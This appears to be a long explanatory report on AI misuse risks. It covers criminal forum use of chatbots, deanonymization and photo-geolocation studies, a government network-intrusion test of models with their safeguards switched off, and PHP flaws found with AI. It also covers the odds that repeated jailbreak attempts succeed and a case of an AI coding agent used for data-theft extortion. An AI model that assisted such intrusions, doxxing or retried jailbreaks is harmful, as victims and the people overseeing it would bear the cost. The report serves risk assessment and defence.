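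The rise from 33% to 56% is also uncertain. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that it may be partly due to investigators getting better at spotting serious misuse. The study has no baseline, so it cannot show how much Claude added.

### What offenders tell each other

The evidence that AI has not lowered the skill needed to produce harmful software comes mainly from *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*. Its dataset contains 97,895 forum threads that mention AI and were started between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and December 2025. Two researchers analysed 3,203 of these threads closely, and one read more than 20,000 others.

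Beginners were excited about AI but reported few results. Many asked for free access to chatbots that sellers advertised as uncensored and built for crime. Those who tried them often complained that the chatbots did not produce working code without an expert's guidance. The apparent developers of one of these chatbots withdrew it and admitted that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". When one user explained how he had tried to disguise known malware with AI, another replied that if criminals worked this way, threat analysts could do their jobs in an hour a day.

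Members who could already program were more satisfied with AI. They found that it saved time on ordinary tasks, though they mostly described using it in their day jobs or for hobbies. The researchers found no credible account of anyone using AI to discover a new vulnerability or make malware harder to detect. To commit crimes, people still relied on scripts that others had written. Newcomers also came to the forums for company and a sense of belonging, which a chatbot that teaches hacking does not offer.

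The researchers later extended the study to July 2026. Vibe coding had spread quickly from January, mostly with Claude, and people used it for the ordinary programming that an illegal business needs. Beginners still complained that they could not get anything useful out of it. Others announced that they had finished a program but then could not make money from it. Freelance programmers on the forums reported falling prices, as one would expect when everybody has the same tool. Some members made money by selling others fake access to Claude.

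People choose what to discuss on forums, and someone with a profitable method has good reason to keep quiet. The researchers reply that if AI had made a real difference, sellers would have begun to offer tools and services based on it, as they did with earlier innovations. But a seller need not mention AI. The ransomware seller Anthropic described advertised on such forums, and customers presumably cared whether the product worked, not who or what wrote it. The researchers found their threads by searching for AI-related words, so they would have missed any advertisement that contained none.

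The findings for 2026 also rest on less evidence. The researchers read 575 threads from that period, but an AI model had picked out most of them, a method that exaggerates how much people talk about vibe coding. In a separate count of product names, threads mentioning Claude rose rapidly in early 2026, so vibe coding probably did spread, but its extent is uncertain. Some of the beginners' disappointment may also be due to the models' safeguards, which forum users found increasingly hard to get round, rather than to a lack of skill.

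### Can both studies be right?

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies looked at different groups of people. Guru and colleagues started with people who had already done something serious with AI, while the forum researchers looked at a much larger group, most of whom had not.

Suppose one in every 100 forum members has used AI to make harmful software that works. In a community of 100,000, that is 1,000 people, enough to keep a company's investigators busy. If each of the 3,203 threads was started by a different member, these people would have started about 32 of them. If only one in ten of those 32 mentioned their success, the researchers would find about three such threads among thousands of complaints and requests for free access.

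"Low-skilled" also covers very different people. The attackers in the Amazon case could not repair a failed attack, but they knew that firewalls have an administrator login page and why stolen login details and backup servers are valuable. A complete beginner would not know to ask about these things. AI may therefore help most when someone knows the steps of an attack but cannot write the tools for it. That would explain both why forum members insist that users must know what to ask for and why technical skill in the banned accounts had so little to do with the rest of the score. This is an inference from a few cases, and neither study tested it.

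AI tools also help experts. In another case from August 2025, a criminal Anthropic called sophisticated used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and sometimes demanded more than $500,000 to keep it secret. The two studies differ most on agents like this. About 80% of the banned accounts had used Claude Code, but the forum researchers found almost no discussion before 2026 of agents that run the daily business of cybercrime. They found only a little afterwards, mostly about routine chores.

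Both studies describe tools that are already out of date. The finding that ready-made scripts serve beginners well enough will probably last, because those scripts are not going away. It is less likely that beginners will remain unable to get anything useful from AI, because that finding depends on agents needing a person to notice their mistakes and change the plan, and agents have become better at both. To settle the matter, researchers could give one group of beginners an agent and another the usual ready-made tools, then compare how far each group gets on a practice network.

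### Why basic security still works

The people who broke into the 600 firewalls relied on carelessness that any administrator could have corrected. A guessed password is not enough if the organisation also requires a code from the administrator's phone, and the attacker has nowhere to enter it if the login page is off the public internet. Both measures work no matter who wrote the attacker's software. Offenders can still try to talk employees into reading out the code, but they have to do this one person at a time.

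Other measures limit the damage after a break-in. Regular updates close known flaws, and the attackers noted updated systems as one reason they failed. Dividing a network into separate parts makes it harder to get from one computer to the next, a step where people who cannot adapt a plan tend to get stuck. Backups that nobody can alter, even with an administrator's password, let a company restore its files without paying a ransom.

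Fixing one company's firewall does little to divert attackers to other companies. Software that tries every firewall it can find will try the careless owners' firewalls anyway, so each owner who fixes the problem reduces the total number of break-ins by one. Precautions inside a network do divert some attacks, because the work there takes the attackers' time, and those who give up easily can spend that time attacking another company.

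Basic security would have helped Bandai Channel less. The boy allegedly used a weakness in the service itself, so strong passwords would not have protected its customers. A limit on how many accounts the system would cancel in an hour might have protected them, but somebody has to think of such a limit in advance. Updates protect only against flaws the software's maker already knows about, and this limitation matters more if AI also makes new flaws easier to find.

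Many of the organisations that neglect these precautions have nobody responsible for them. A dental practice, for example, may not know that the firewall a contractor installed years ago has a login page. Manufacturers can help by selling devices that, by default, keep the login page off the internet and require a second proof of identity.

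## What can AI find out about a person from scattered traces?

AI models can guess a stranger's age or home city from ordinary posts, often work out roughly where someone took a photograph, and sometimes identify the person behind an anonymous account. Strong passwords and firewalls don't protect information that people have already made public. Skilled investigators could already do all of this, but AI makes it faster and cheaper, and lets people without the skill or patience do it too. Researchers have measured these abilities in many tests, but there are few documented cases of stalkers using them.

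### How harmless facts add up

Suppose a woman who posts anonymously lives in a city with 500,000 adults. Separate posts mention that she works as a nurse, grew up in Portugal and takes cello lessons. If one adult in 50 is a nurse, 10,000 people fit the first clue. If one in 100 grew up in Portugal, about 100 of those nurses remain. If one in 200 plays the cello and the three facts are unrelated, she is probably the only person who fits all three. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) cites an estimate by the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney that postcode, sex and date of birth together single out about 87% of Americans.

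A model can use such clues because it has learned which facts tend to go together. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a commuter who complains about waiting for a "hook turn". GPT-4 inferred that the writer lived in Melbourne, where this kind of turn is common. One such clue is weak evidence, since the writer could be a visitor, but a model can combine dozens of them from years of posts. An agent can then search the web for people who fit.

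This kind of matching has many good uses. Volunteers can compare a missing person's last photographs with possible places, and families can sort unlabelled holiday pictures. Journalists locate news photographs to check their captions. *GeoRC* (Talreja, Diao and colleagues, 2026) mentions an early example. Frederick Cook claimed to have climbed Denali in 1906, but his picture of the summit turned out to show a different mountain.

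### Guessing age, home and income

Staab and colleagues read 520 Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments and recorded eight traits wherever they could work them out. Nine models then guessed the same traits. GPT-4 did best, with 85.5% of its first guesses correct, including 86% for location, 78% for age and 63% for income. Using the models cost about a hundredth as much as using human readers and took about 1/240 of the time.

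The "correct" answers were the researchers' own conclusions, which the Reddit users never confirmed, so the 85.5% measures how often GPT-4 agreed with careful human readers. The researchers also chose forums where people were likely to reveal personal details, and someone who posts only about chess would be harder to profile. But GPT-4 is now an old model, and it still got the location right about 55% of the time after a commercial tool had deleted place names, ages, employers and similar details.

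### Naming the person behind an account

Long before chatbots, researchers could work out who a person was, not just details such as age and city, but they had to write special programs to do it. In a well-known case, they matched "anonymous" film ratings released by Netflix to named reviews elsewhere. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, repeated the test with groups of 1,000 Netflix users. Given only two of a user's ratings, with inexact scores and dates, an agent based on GPT-5 found the right record 79% of the time, compared with 56% to 60% for the older program and 53% for an agent based on Claude 4.5. The AI agents were not always more accurate than the older program, but nobody had to design a matching method for them.

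In another test, the agent based on Claude 4.5 linked anonymous records to the right person in 16 of 20 cases, even though the request was for an ordinary analysis and did not ask who the person was. An office worker who requests such an analysis could therefore identify someone by accident.

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest tests on real online accounts. The researchers removed names, links and other direct identifiers from the accounts of 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. An AI agent with web search then named 226 of them correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and mostly gave no name for the rest. Each attempt cost $1 to $4 and took minutes. The researchers estimate that a human investigator could need hours.

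People who link their forum account to their CV are not trying to hide, and they probably reveal more in their posts than people who are. The researchers acknowledge this, and they did not test accounts on these sites whose owners really wanted to stay anonymous. Accounts with more posts are also easier to link. When the researchers split Reddit users' film discussions into two profiles and tried to match them, they could link only 3% of users who had mentioned one film in both halves, but 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more. At these rates, nine in ten matches were correct.

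Wen and Li ran a newer test in October 2026. They had a model write 822 fictional interviews based on real people who had introduced themselves publicly on Reddit, with names and other direct identifiers removed. The best five of 15 set-ups identified 47% to 48% of these people, and two of the five used open-weight models. Three open-weight models identified 15% to 28% without searching the web, using only what they had learned in training. These people had an unusually large public presence, so the rate for the general population would be lower.

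### Where did someone take this photograph?

Most tests of photo location use street scenes or tourist pictures, but *Doxing via the Lens* (Luo, Lu and colleagues, 2025) used 500 photographs taken in California that resembled private posts, including selfies and pictures around homes. It compared 13 models with 268 people who could search the internet but had little experience of locating photographs. GPT-5's median error was 4.4 kilometres, compared with 37 kilometres for the people.

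That comparison makes GPT-5 look better than it was, because it gave no usable address for about a fifth of the photographs, while the people answered nearly every time. A fairer measure is the share of all 500 photographs placed within 564 metres, the distance within which California law treats location as sensitive. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did this for 20% of the photographs, compared with 6% for the untrained people. An error of four kilometres leaves a whole district to search, but that may be enough for someone who already knows the victim's car or front door.

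Experts are much better than the people in that trial. Talreja and colleagues compared models with three champions of GeoGuessr, a game in which players guess where a street scene is. The champions named the right country for 90% to 97% of scenes, and the best models did so for 88% to 91%. The models were worse at explaining their answers, and sometimes cited details that were not in the picture.

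By November 2026, general models had overtaken programs built for locating photographs. *Where or Who?* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash placed 24% of 4,536 pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr within one kilometre. GeoRanker, a specialised program, at first scored 33%, but three quarters of the test pictures came from photographers who also had pictures in the collection that such programs commonly use for reference. When the researchers removed those photographers' pictures from GeoRanker's database, its score fell to 12%, compared with 25% when they removed the same number of mostly random pictures. GeoRanker had partly been recognising the photographer instead of the place. This makes its original score misleading, but it also shows a real risk for people who have already published pictures with known locations.

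### Searching by face

A face-recognition program turns a picture of a face into a list of numbers and looks for stored pictures with similar numbers. According to MacRumors (2026), two Harvard students used Meta's camera glasses with the face-search service PimEyes to identify strangers in Boston in 2024. Android Authority reports that their system also found telephone numbers and home addresses, and that the students said they would not release it. The demonstration showed that ordinary products could be combined in this way, but not how often the result would be wrong.

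Meta has worked on face recognition for its glasses under the name "Name Tag". According to nextpit, one stated purpose is to help blind and partially sighted people recognise others. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2026) quotes a WIRED investigation from June that found code for the feature in an app on millions of phones. More than 70 advocacy groups had already asked Meta to drop it because stalkers and abusers could use it to silently identify strangers. Digital Trends reports that Meta replied that it had not launched any such feature for consumers and was not building a central database of faces. MacRumors adds that the planned feature would reportedly not let wearers look up everyone they meet. Such a limit would protect strangers better than a rule against misuse, because the glasses cannot detect why the wearer wants a name.

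### How far can anyone trust a single match?

A tool that is right in most tests can still be wrong about most of the people it picks out. Suppose that someone compares a blurred photograph of an attacker with pictures of 10,000 local people, using a program that wrongly matches an innocent person only 0.1% of the time:

10,000 × 0.001 = 10

About ten innocent people will match. If the attacker lives elsewhere, every match is wrong. If he is among the 10,000 and the program finds him, there are about 11 matches, and each has about a 9% chance of being him.

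Anonymous accounts pose the same problem, because many of their owners have left too few traces for anyone to find them. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for the share of named people who are the right ones. In simpler notation:

share correct = p × R / (p × R + p × W + (1 − p) × F)

Here *p* is the share of account owners who can be found. Among those owners, *R* is the share for whom the tool names the right person, and *W* is the share for whom it names a wrong person. *F* is how often it names somebody when the owner cannot be found.

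In the Hacker News test, everyone could be found, so *p* was 1. The tool named 67% of them correctly (*R*) and 7% wrongly (*W*), so about 90% of the names it gave were right. If *R* and *W* stayed the same but only one owner in 100 could be found, and the tool named somebody for 5% of the others, only about 12% of the names would be right.

A cautious tool can avoid some of these errors by naming people only when the evidence is strong. Lermen and colleagues calculate that even if only one person in 10,000 could be found, their tool could still find 9% of those people, and nine in ten of the names it gave would be correct. But to do this, it would have to give a wrong name in only about one in a million cases where the person can't be found, and they tested only 5,000 such cases. Even if the tool made no mistakes in those 5,000, its true error rate could be as high as six in 10,000, and then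 fewer than 2% of the names it gave would be correct.

Models can also estimate their confidence in each guess, and these estimates can be useful. In Wen and Li's test, the six strongest set-ups with web search got 18% to 45% of all their guesses right, but 89% to 97% of their high-confidence guesses. Another model's high-confidence guesses were right only 44% of the time, so a user would have to know how reliable each model's estimates are. Everyone in the test could be found online, so accuracy would be lower in ordinary use.

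Confidently identifying the wrong person can do serious harm. If a crowd wrongly decides that a teacher wrote a hateful anonymous post, she may receive threats at home and have no way to prove that she didn't write it. Mistakes by more established tools already affect innocent people. Techdirt, for example, describes American police stopping drivers because of errors by automatic number-plate cameras.

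### Stalking, abuse and doxxing

Doxxing is publishing someone's private details to expose them to harassment. Until recently, anyone who wanted to doxx an anonymous critic usually had to spend hours searching, and most people who lose their temper online calm down sooner than that. If AI can do the search in minutes for a few dollars, someone can finish it while still angry. AI may make less difference to an obsessive stalker who is willing to search every evening for a month, unless he lacks the skill to do it himself.

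Domestic abuse is different because the abuser already knows the victim. A woman who has left a violent partner may ask for advice on an anonymous forum. He knows her job, her illnesses and her dog's name, so he only has to check whether a few accounts fit her rather than search among millions of strangers. Tests in which a model starts with no personal knowledge of the target may therefore understate the danger to her.

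There are few documented cases of people using AI to find a victim, and stalkers have found victims without it. In 2019 a man worked out where the Japanese singer Ena Matsuoka lived, partly from reflections in her eyes in selfies. Luo and colleagues imitated this case in some of their test pictures. *On social media, he saw a woman he’d never met* (Komando, 2026) describes two arrests within two weeks of American men accused of tracking down women they had seen only on social media, for which ordinary searching may have been enough.

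One recent stalking case involved ChatGPT, but there is no evidence that the chatbot traced anyone. *Man Flagged by ChatGPT Pleads Guilty in Stalking Case* (Colton, 2026) reports that a Florida man pleaded guilty in August 2026. He had told ChatGPT about his former girlfriend's interests and the places she often went, and later wrote that he would kill her, according to *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese retelling of a USA Today story. OpenAI reported him to the FBI. He already knew where she went, and the records that police received contained only his messages, not ChatGPT's replies.

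The small number of cases is weak evidence that such searches are rare. A victim may learn that a stalker has her address without learning how he found it. Police who arrest him for threats also have little reason to find out whether he used a chatbot or a search engine.

### Limits in products and in law

AI companies can train models to refuse to identify people or find their homes. In Luo and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 4 gave a usable address for only 24% of the photographs, compared with 83% for GPT-4.1 and 89% for the open-weight Llama 4 Maverick. Wen and Li found that an instruction to protect privacy reduced correct identifications from 75% to 22% on a set of 143 interviews. But when models withheld the name, they still described the person's distinguishing details in 58% of cases, which somebody could use to continue the search. Lermen and colleagues doubt that companies can reliably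 detect such searches, because each step looks like ordinary summarising or comparing. They suggest that websites limit how many posts an outsider can collect, which would hinder mass searches more than a search for one person.

Data-protection law covers much of this information. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation applies to any information about an "identifiable" person, so a record may still be covered after the name is deleted. The regulation is most useful against companies that collect faces or posts in bulk. It exempts purely personal activities, which may include a man's private search for his former partner but would not include publishing her address to the world. Victims usually depend on laws against stalking and threats, which apply regardless of how the offender found the victim.

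### What individuals can do

People can make themselves harder to find by posting less about themselves under any one name, using separate accounts for separate subjects, deleting old posts, and waiting until they have left a place before sharing a picture of it. Removing only the obvious clues gives limited protection. A tool that masks names and places reduced average accuracy on Wen and Li's 143 interviews from 75% to 62%. Replacing true details with false ones reduced it to 34%, but people who want honest advice about an illness or a marriage cannot change many of the facts.

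Clues to where a photograph was taken are also hard to remove. Luo and colleagues found that blurring the revealing parts left other clues, such as plants and building styles. *Not Where You Think* (2026) describes research on altering pictures before people post them, but notes that one earlier tool does not deal with models that reason from clue to clue.

People cannot control what others publish about them. A friend may post a group photograph, an employer may list its staff, and strangers may have copied a post before its author deleted it. Someone who is being stalked also has to consider spyware, tracking devices and shared accounts. In *AI chatbots are falling prey to manipulative prompts that could help stalkers*, Mehrotra (2026) advises victims to get human help with these threats before trusting what a chatbot tells them.

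## What does cheap trial and error put within reach?

An AI tool that usually fails can still solve a problem if it can try thousands of times and a reliable test picks out the attempt that worked. Trial and error has made AI very good at finding flaws in software, because a computer can test each attempt in seconds. It has helped much less for anyone trying to make a chemical weapon, because only laboratory work can show whether a design works. In a British test in November 2026, one of the strongest models broke into a well-protected network without human help. But the AI-assisted attacks that British officials see in practice still rely on known kinds of weakness.

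### Propose, check, repeat

Computer scientists call trial and error "generate-and-test". A model generates an answer, a check accepts or rejects it, and the loop repeats until an answer passes or the money runs out. A school can make its timetable with software that generates one, checks whether any teacher has to be in two rooms at once, and tries again if so. A coding agent that reruns a program after each repair does much the same, but can also use the error message from one attempt to improve the next.

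The cost of checking a model's proposals often matters more than the quality of the model. Suppose one proposal in 10,000 is good and each costs a cent to produce. If checking is free, finding a good one costs about $100 on average. If every check requires a $500 laboratory test, finding one costs about $5 million.

The check also has to be reliable. If only one proposal in 10,000 works and the check wrongly accepts one bad proposal in 100, about 100 bad proposals will pass along with the good one, and somebody will need a better test to tell them apart.

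Factoring large numbers is a harmless example of a task whose answers can be checked with certainty. A security company published the 270-digit number RSA-896 as a challenge to find the two prime numbers that multiply to give it. There are far too many candidates to guess, but anyone can check an answer with a single multiplication. The speed of a factoring program is also easy to measure, so a coding agent can keep the changes that make it faster and drop the rest.

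### The arithmetic of many tries

If each try succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If *p* is one in 10,000, a single try fails 99.99% of the time. The chance that 10,000 tries all fail is 0.9999 to the power of 10,000, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one success is about 63%. With 30,000 tries, that chance rises to about 95%.

The formula assumes that the tries are independent, so a failure doesn't change the odds of success on the next try. In practice, a model may keep repeating the same mistake. Suppose that half of all programs contain a flaw that the model finds once in 5,000 tries, and the other half contain none that it can find. The average success rate is still one in 10,000 tries. But after 30,000 tries on one program, the chance of success is only about 50%, and further tries add almost nothing. However, an agent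 that learns from its failures can do better than the formula predicts.

Defenders can sometimes limit the number of tries. A thief who guesses the four-digit code of a stolen bank card has a 0.03% chance of success if the machine keeps the card after three wrong guesses. Attackers who have their own copy of a program can test it as often as they like. But to get into a company's network, they eventually have to try their attacks on the company's own computers, where each failure may set off an alarm.

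### Forty thousand molecules

*Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known case of using a search for a harmful goal. Some of the researchers worked at a small company whose software designs drugs. One model generates molecules and others predict their properties. Predicted toxicity normally counts against a molecule, but for a conference on the misuse of new technology, the researchers made it count in a molecule's favour. They had about 40,000 candidates in under six hours.

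According to *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review of drug design, the candidates included known chemical-warfare agents and new structures that the software predicted would be even more toxic. The known agents suggest that the search was moving toward toxic compounds, but they don't show that the predictions for the new molecules were correct, and nobody made or tested those molecules.

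The check in this search was quick because it was only a prediction. Such predictions extrapolate from molecules that chemists have already measured and tend to be least reliable for molecules unlike those. Drug companies have trained chemists and lawful suppliers, and most of their promising candidates still fail in the laboratory. Someone who wanted a weapon would have to make the substance without those advantages, produce enough of it, keep it stable and find a way to expose people to it, and a computer cannot check any of these steps in a second.

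A list of toxic molecules also adds little for a novice. Chemists have known of substances deadly enough for war for more than a century, but most people lack the ability to make and handle them. A state laboratory that already has this ability could gain more from new candidate molecules.

*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* argues that the danger lies in how easily the researchers redirected the software, whether or not the molecules would have worked. That is a fair reading of the experiment, but the researchers already had the software and knew how to interpret its results.

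### A criminal group with a new flaw

In software, it is often easy to check reliably whether an attack works, because the attacker either gets in or doesn't, and anyone with a copy of the program can test this in private. Security researchers have automated parts of the search for flaws for decades, but older tools mostly look for inputs that make a program crash. AI models can also analyze the code and find places where its logic contradicts what the programmer intended.

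Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes criminals who apparently used AI for this. Several prominent groups were planning to attack many organisations at once through a flaw in a popular tool for managing computer systems. The tool's makers did not know about the flaw, which let an intruder with a valid user name and password skip the second proof of identity.

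Google has "high confidence" that an AI model helped the criminals find the flaw and write the program that exploited it. The program contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score, both typical of AI-written code. This is good evidence that AI wrote the program, but weaker evidence that AI found the flaw, since a person could have found it and left the writing to a model. The type of flaw supports Google's view, because it was a mistake in the targeted software's logic, which older flaw-finding tools often miss. Google told the software's makers about the flaw and believes it may have prevented the attack.

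The groups were experienced, so the case doesn't show that beginners can find new flaws.

### A network with no planted way in

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gives them simulated company networks to break into. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one, a small and weakly defended network in which the institute had left a route for the attacker. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports on a much harder network with no deliberate way in.

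Zero Energy imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute spent five months building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the typical times and costs for three OpenAI models:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
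|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The two Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, rather than only trying known attacks one after another. The institute had not seen models do this in these tests before.

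The conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off the safeguards that normally make them refuse such work. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), a setup error also gave them more initial access to internal systems than the institute had intended, but no login details. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. It had automated security controls, but nobody was watching for intruders and responding to them.

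The absence of defenders may matter most, because it meant that Zero Energy did not test the ability to avoid detection. In September the security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on separate tasks and found that this ability had hardly improved. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives the model a score of 52% for avoiding detection, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The score for finding and exploiting vulnerabilities rose from 85% to 100%. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

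However, Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes the AI Security Institute as calling its results "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models' new behaviour suggests that they can do more than the test showed. GPT-5.6 Sol might also have succeeded with more time or different instructions.

GPT-6.2 Astra broke into this network in all 12 runs, which shows that it can do so reliably. Because every run used the same network, we can't infer much about what share of other networks it could break into. But at $168 a run, an attacker would not need a reliable model. If it succeeded only one time in five on a harder network, ten runs would cost $1,680 and give an 89% chance of at least one success, again assuming the tries are independent. On a real network they might not be, because the first failure could alert the defenders and make later tries less likely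 to work.

The institute had no group of human attackers to compare with, so the test doesn't measure uplift. As Thesis9 points out, reports that contrasted five months with five hours were comparing the time it took to build the test with the time the fastest run took to pass it.

### The race to patch PHP

By some estimates, more than 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. On 21 October 2026 PHP's developers released emergency fixes for two flaws that could let an outsider run programs on a website's server without logging in. Security researchers had found both with the help of AI.

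Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that one of the flaws had first come up in an outside security audit in 2024. PHP's developers knew of no way to use it to take over a server, and they feared that any fix would break other people's software, so the work stalled. On 11 August 2026, the security firm Calif reported what an attacker could do with the flaw. The repair then became the security team's top priority, but it still took ten weeks.

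OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes how the company, which had funded Calif's audit, worked with PHP's developers and internet companies to prepare protection before the announcement. The flaw stayed secret until two days before the release, when rumours began to spread on social media and Calif mistakenly published a video of an attack. The PHP Foundation, which supports the language's development, also accuses the security company Chainguard of distributing the fix early. Anyone who has both the old and the repaired version of a program can compare them to find the flaw, so distributing a fix early helps attackers while most users are still waiting for it.

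Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, describes many websites going offline before the fixes arrived. Amazon had already recorded an attempted attack on 17 October but could not tell whether it would have worked, according to EconoTimes' *PHP Patched Two Critical Flaws Amid AI Research and Exploit Attempts* (2026). By the day of the release, the internet company Cloudflare had also seen attempted attacks, Greig reports.

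Many websites will remain exposed for much longer. Greig cites an estimate by the security company Cisco Talos that about half of the vulnerable systems may never receive the fix. Developers no longer update versions of PHP older than 8.2. Although AI shortened the search for the flaws, someone still has to install the fix on each server.

### What can the public do with the versions on sale?

Zero Energy shows what a model can do when its developer removes the restrictions for a government tester. The AI Security Institute's technical report on the test, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), states that the results do not reflect public use. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cyber risk, a level it defines partly as the ability to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. The company released the model with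 tighter safeguards and reserved a less restricted version for approved security specialists.

In OpenAI's own tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to get harmful cyber help from it, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Trial and error weakens this protection too. If each try had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would have an 83% chance of getting at least one answer. But OpenAI can see repeated attempts, and it applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. One answer is also far less than the many hours of uninterrupted work the models did in the test.

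The PHP case suggests that experts can do a lot with ordinary access to AI models. In *PHP2Shell*, Constantin (2026) quotes Calif as saying it used only generally available models and no special tools, although Krazit describes OpenAI's programme as a way to get restricted models. Calif also said that knowing PHP's history mattered more than the model. If so, a capable person did not need the strongest AI to find a flaw affecting much of the web, but a novice with the same model might not have known where to look.

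Most offenders seem to be doing something simpler. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC had seen a marked rise since September in attacks carried out with AI agents. The attackers mostly combined freely available hacking software with cheap open-weight models or access bought from illegal resellers. They used no new weaknesses, and the tools gave them no ability that a typical attacker had lacked. But the agents made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, much as in the break-ins at 600 firewalls, where attackers guessed the passwords.

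This gap between the test and ordinary crime may not last. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every attempt at Zero Energy, but two later models had solved it by November. When an open-weight model reaches the same level, anyone with enough computing power will be able to run it without OpenAI's safeguards.

### Do attackers or defenders gain more?

An attacker needs only one flaw, so a defender has to deal with all of them. If 1,000 computers have one weak point each and a company repairs 99% of them, an attacker still has ten ways in.

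Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, points out that an attacker's software can detect at once whether an attack has worked (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Defenders often have no such signal, since a quiet week may mean that a new measure works or that nobody attacked. Mistakes also do more harm to defenders. A failed attack may cost the attacker a few cents, but a bad repair can shut down the system it was meant to protect, so a person has to approve each repair. PHP's developers hesitated for this reason in 2024.

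Defenders have advantages too. They know what their code is supposed to do, and they can search it for flaws before release, when no attacker has a copy. One repair can protect every customer who installs it, whereas an attacker has to break into each victim separately. OpenAI uses the term "Defender's Window" for the time in which defenders can find flaws before criminals do.

The PHP flaws give some support to this view. Wiz, a security company owned by Google, found both independently of Calif, using some of the same AI. If attackers' searches overlap with defenders' in the same way, defenders who search first will remove many of the flaws that attackers would have found. The overlap also means that a criminal could have found the PHP flaws during the ten weeks PHP's developers spent preparing the repair.

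Attackers and defenders are both searching for software vulnerabilities faster. Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, notes that the developers of Linux, a widely used operating system, repaired more than a thousand vulnerabilities in its core in one month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Horne still expected many more attacks, because AI can also find and exploit weaknesses that organisations have tolerated for years.

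Defenders probably gain most where someone maintains the software and updates install automatically, as on most phones, while attackers gain most from old equipment that nobody maintains. Faster discovery of flaws can make things worse for the owners of that equipment, because attackers can learn about each flaw from the published repair, which the equipment won't receive.

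## Does AI advice help novices do dangerous laboratory work or plan violence?

AI advice makes novices much better at solving biology problems on a computer. The largest trial in a real laboratory found no clear gain on its main measure, but it tested models from 2025 and was too small to rule out a moderate effect. Some people who carried out violent attacks had consulted chatbots. In the cases below, there is little evidence that a chatbot gave the attackers practical information they could not have found with a web search.

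### Knowing about a procedure and carrying it out

Laboratory work requires tacit knowledge, which people pick up through practice and find hard to put into words. It includes steady hands and a sense of why an experiment failed. Reading is not enough to gain it, just as someone who has only read about driving may still stall the car at the first junction. A novice also needs equipment and materials, which a chatbot cannot supply.

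In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ouagrham-Gormley argues that people who warn about AI and biological weapons overrate written instructions. Her main example is a Soviet factory in Kazakhstan that received samples and detailed instructions for a weapon designed elsewhere. The factory took five years to produce it, and its staff could not fill the gaps in their knowledge until some of the designers came to work beside them.

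Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) reply in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that this kind of argument lumps together skills that differ greatly in difficulty. They say expert judgment takes years to develop but basic manual techniques take only weeks, and they believe the simplest forms of misuse require little more. The Soviet factory had to produce a weapon in bulk, so its troubles may be a poor guide to what a small group could do. But most students who learn laboratory skills quickly have teachers and a working laboratory, and they don't have to hide what they are doing.

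Chatbots might narrow the gap because they can respond to the person asking. Unlike a printed protocol, a chatbot can explain an unfamiliar word, comment on a photograph of a failed experiment, and answer the same question repeatedly. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) concludes that models can already guide motivated users. Ouagrham-Gormley objects that novices cannot tell when the guidance is wrong.

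### Large gains on a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer. Ten had no scientific background and alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47 had technical training and typically did one task, either with AI or without. Participants working with AI could use several leading models. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

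Average accuracy rose about 3.5-fold, from about 5% without AI to over 17% with it. The paper describes this as "4.16× more accurate", but that figure is an odds ratio. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so they grow faster than the chance of success itself.

On a test of practical virology problems, novices scored 28% with AI and 5% without it, while experts without AI scored 22%. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which probably made the novices look better by comparison. The AI models often scored higher alone than the novices using them did, for example 49% versus 25% on a molecular biology test.

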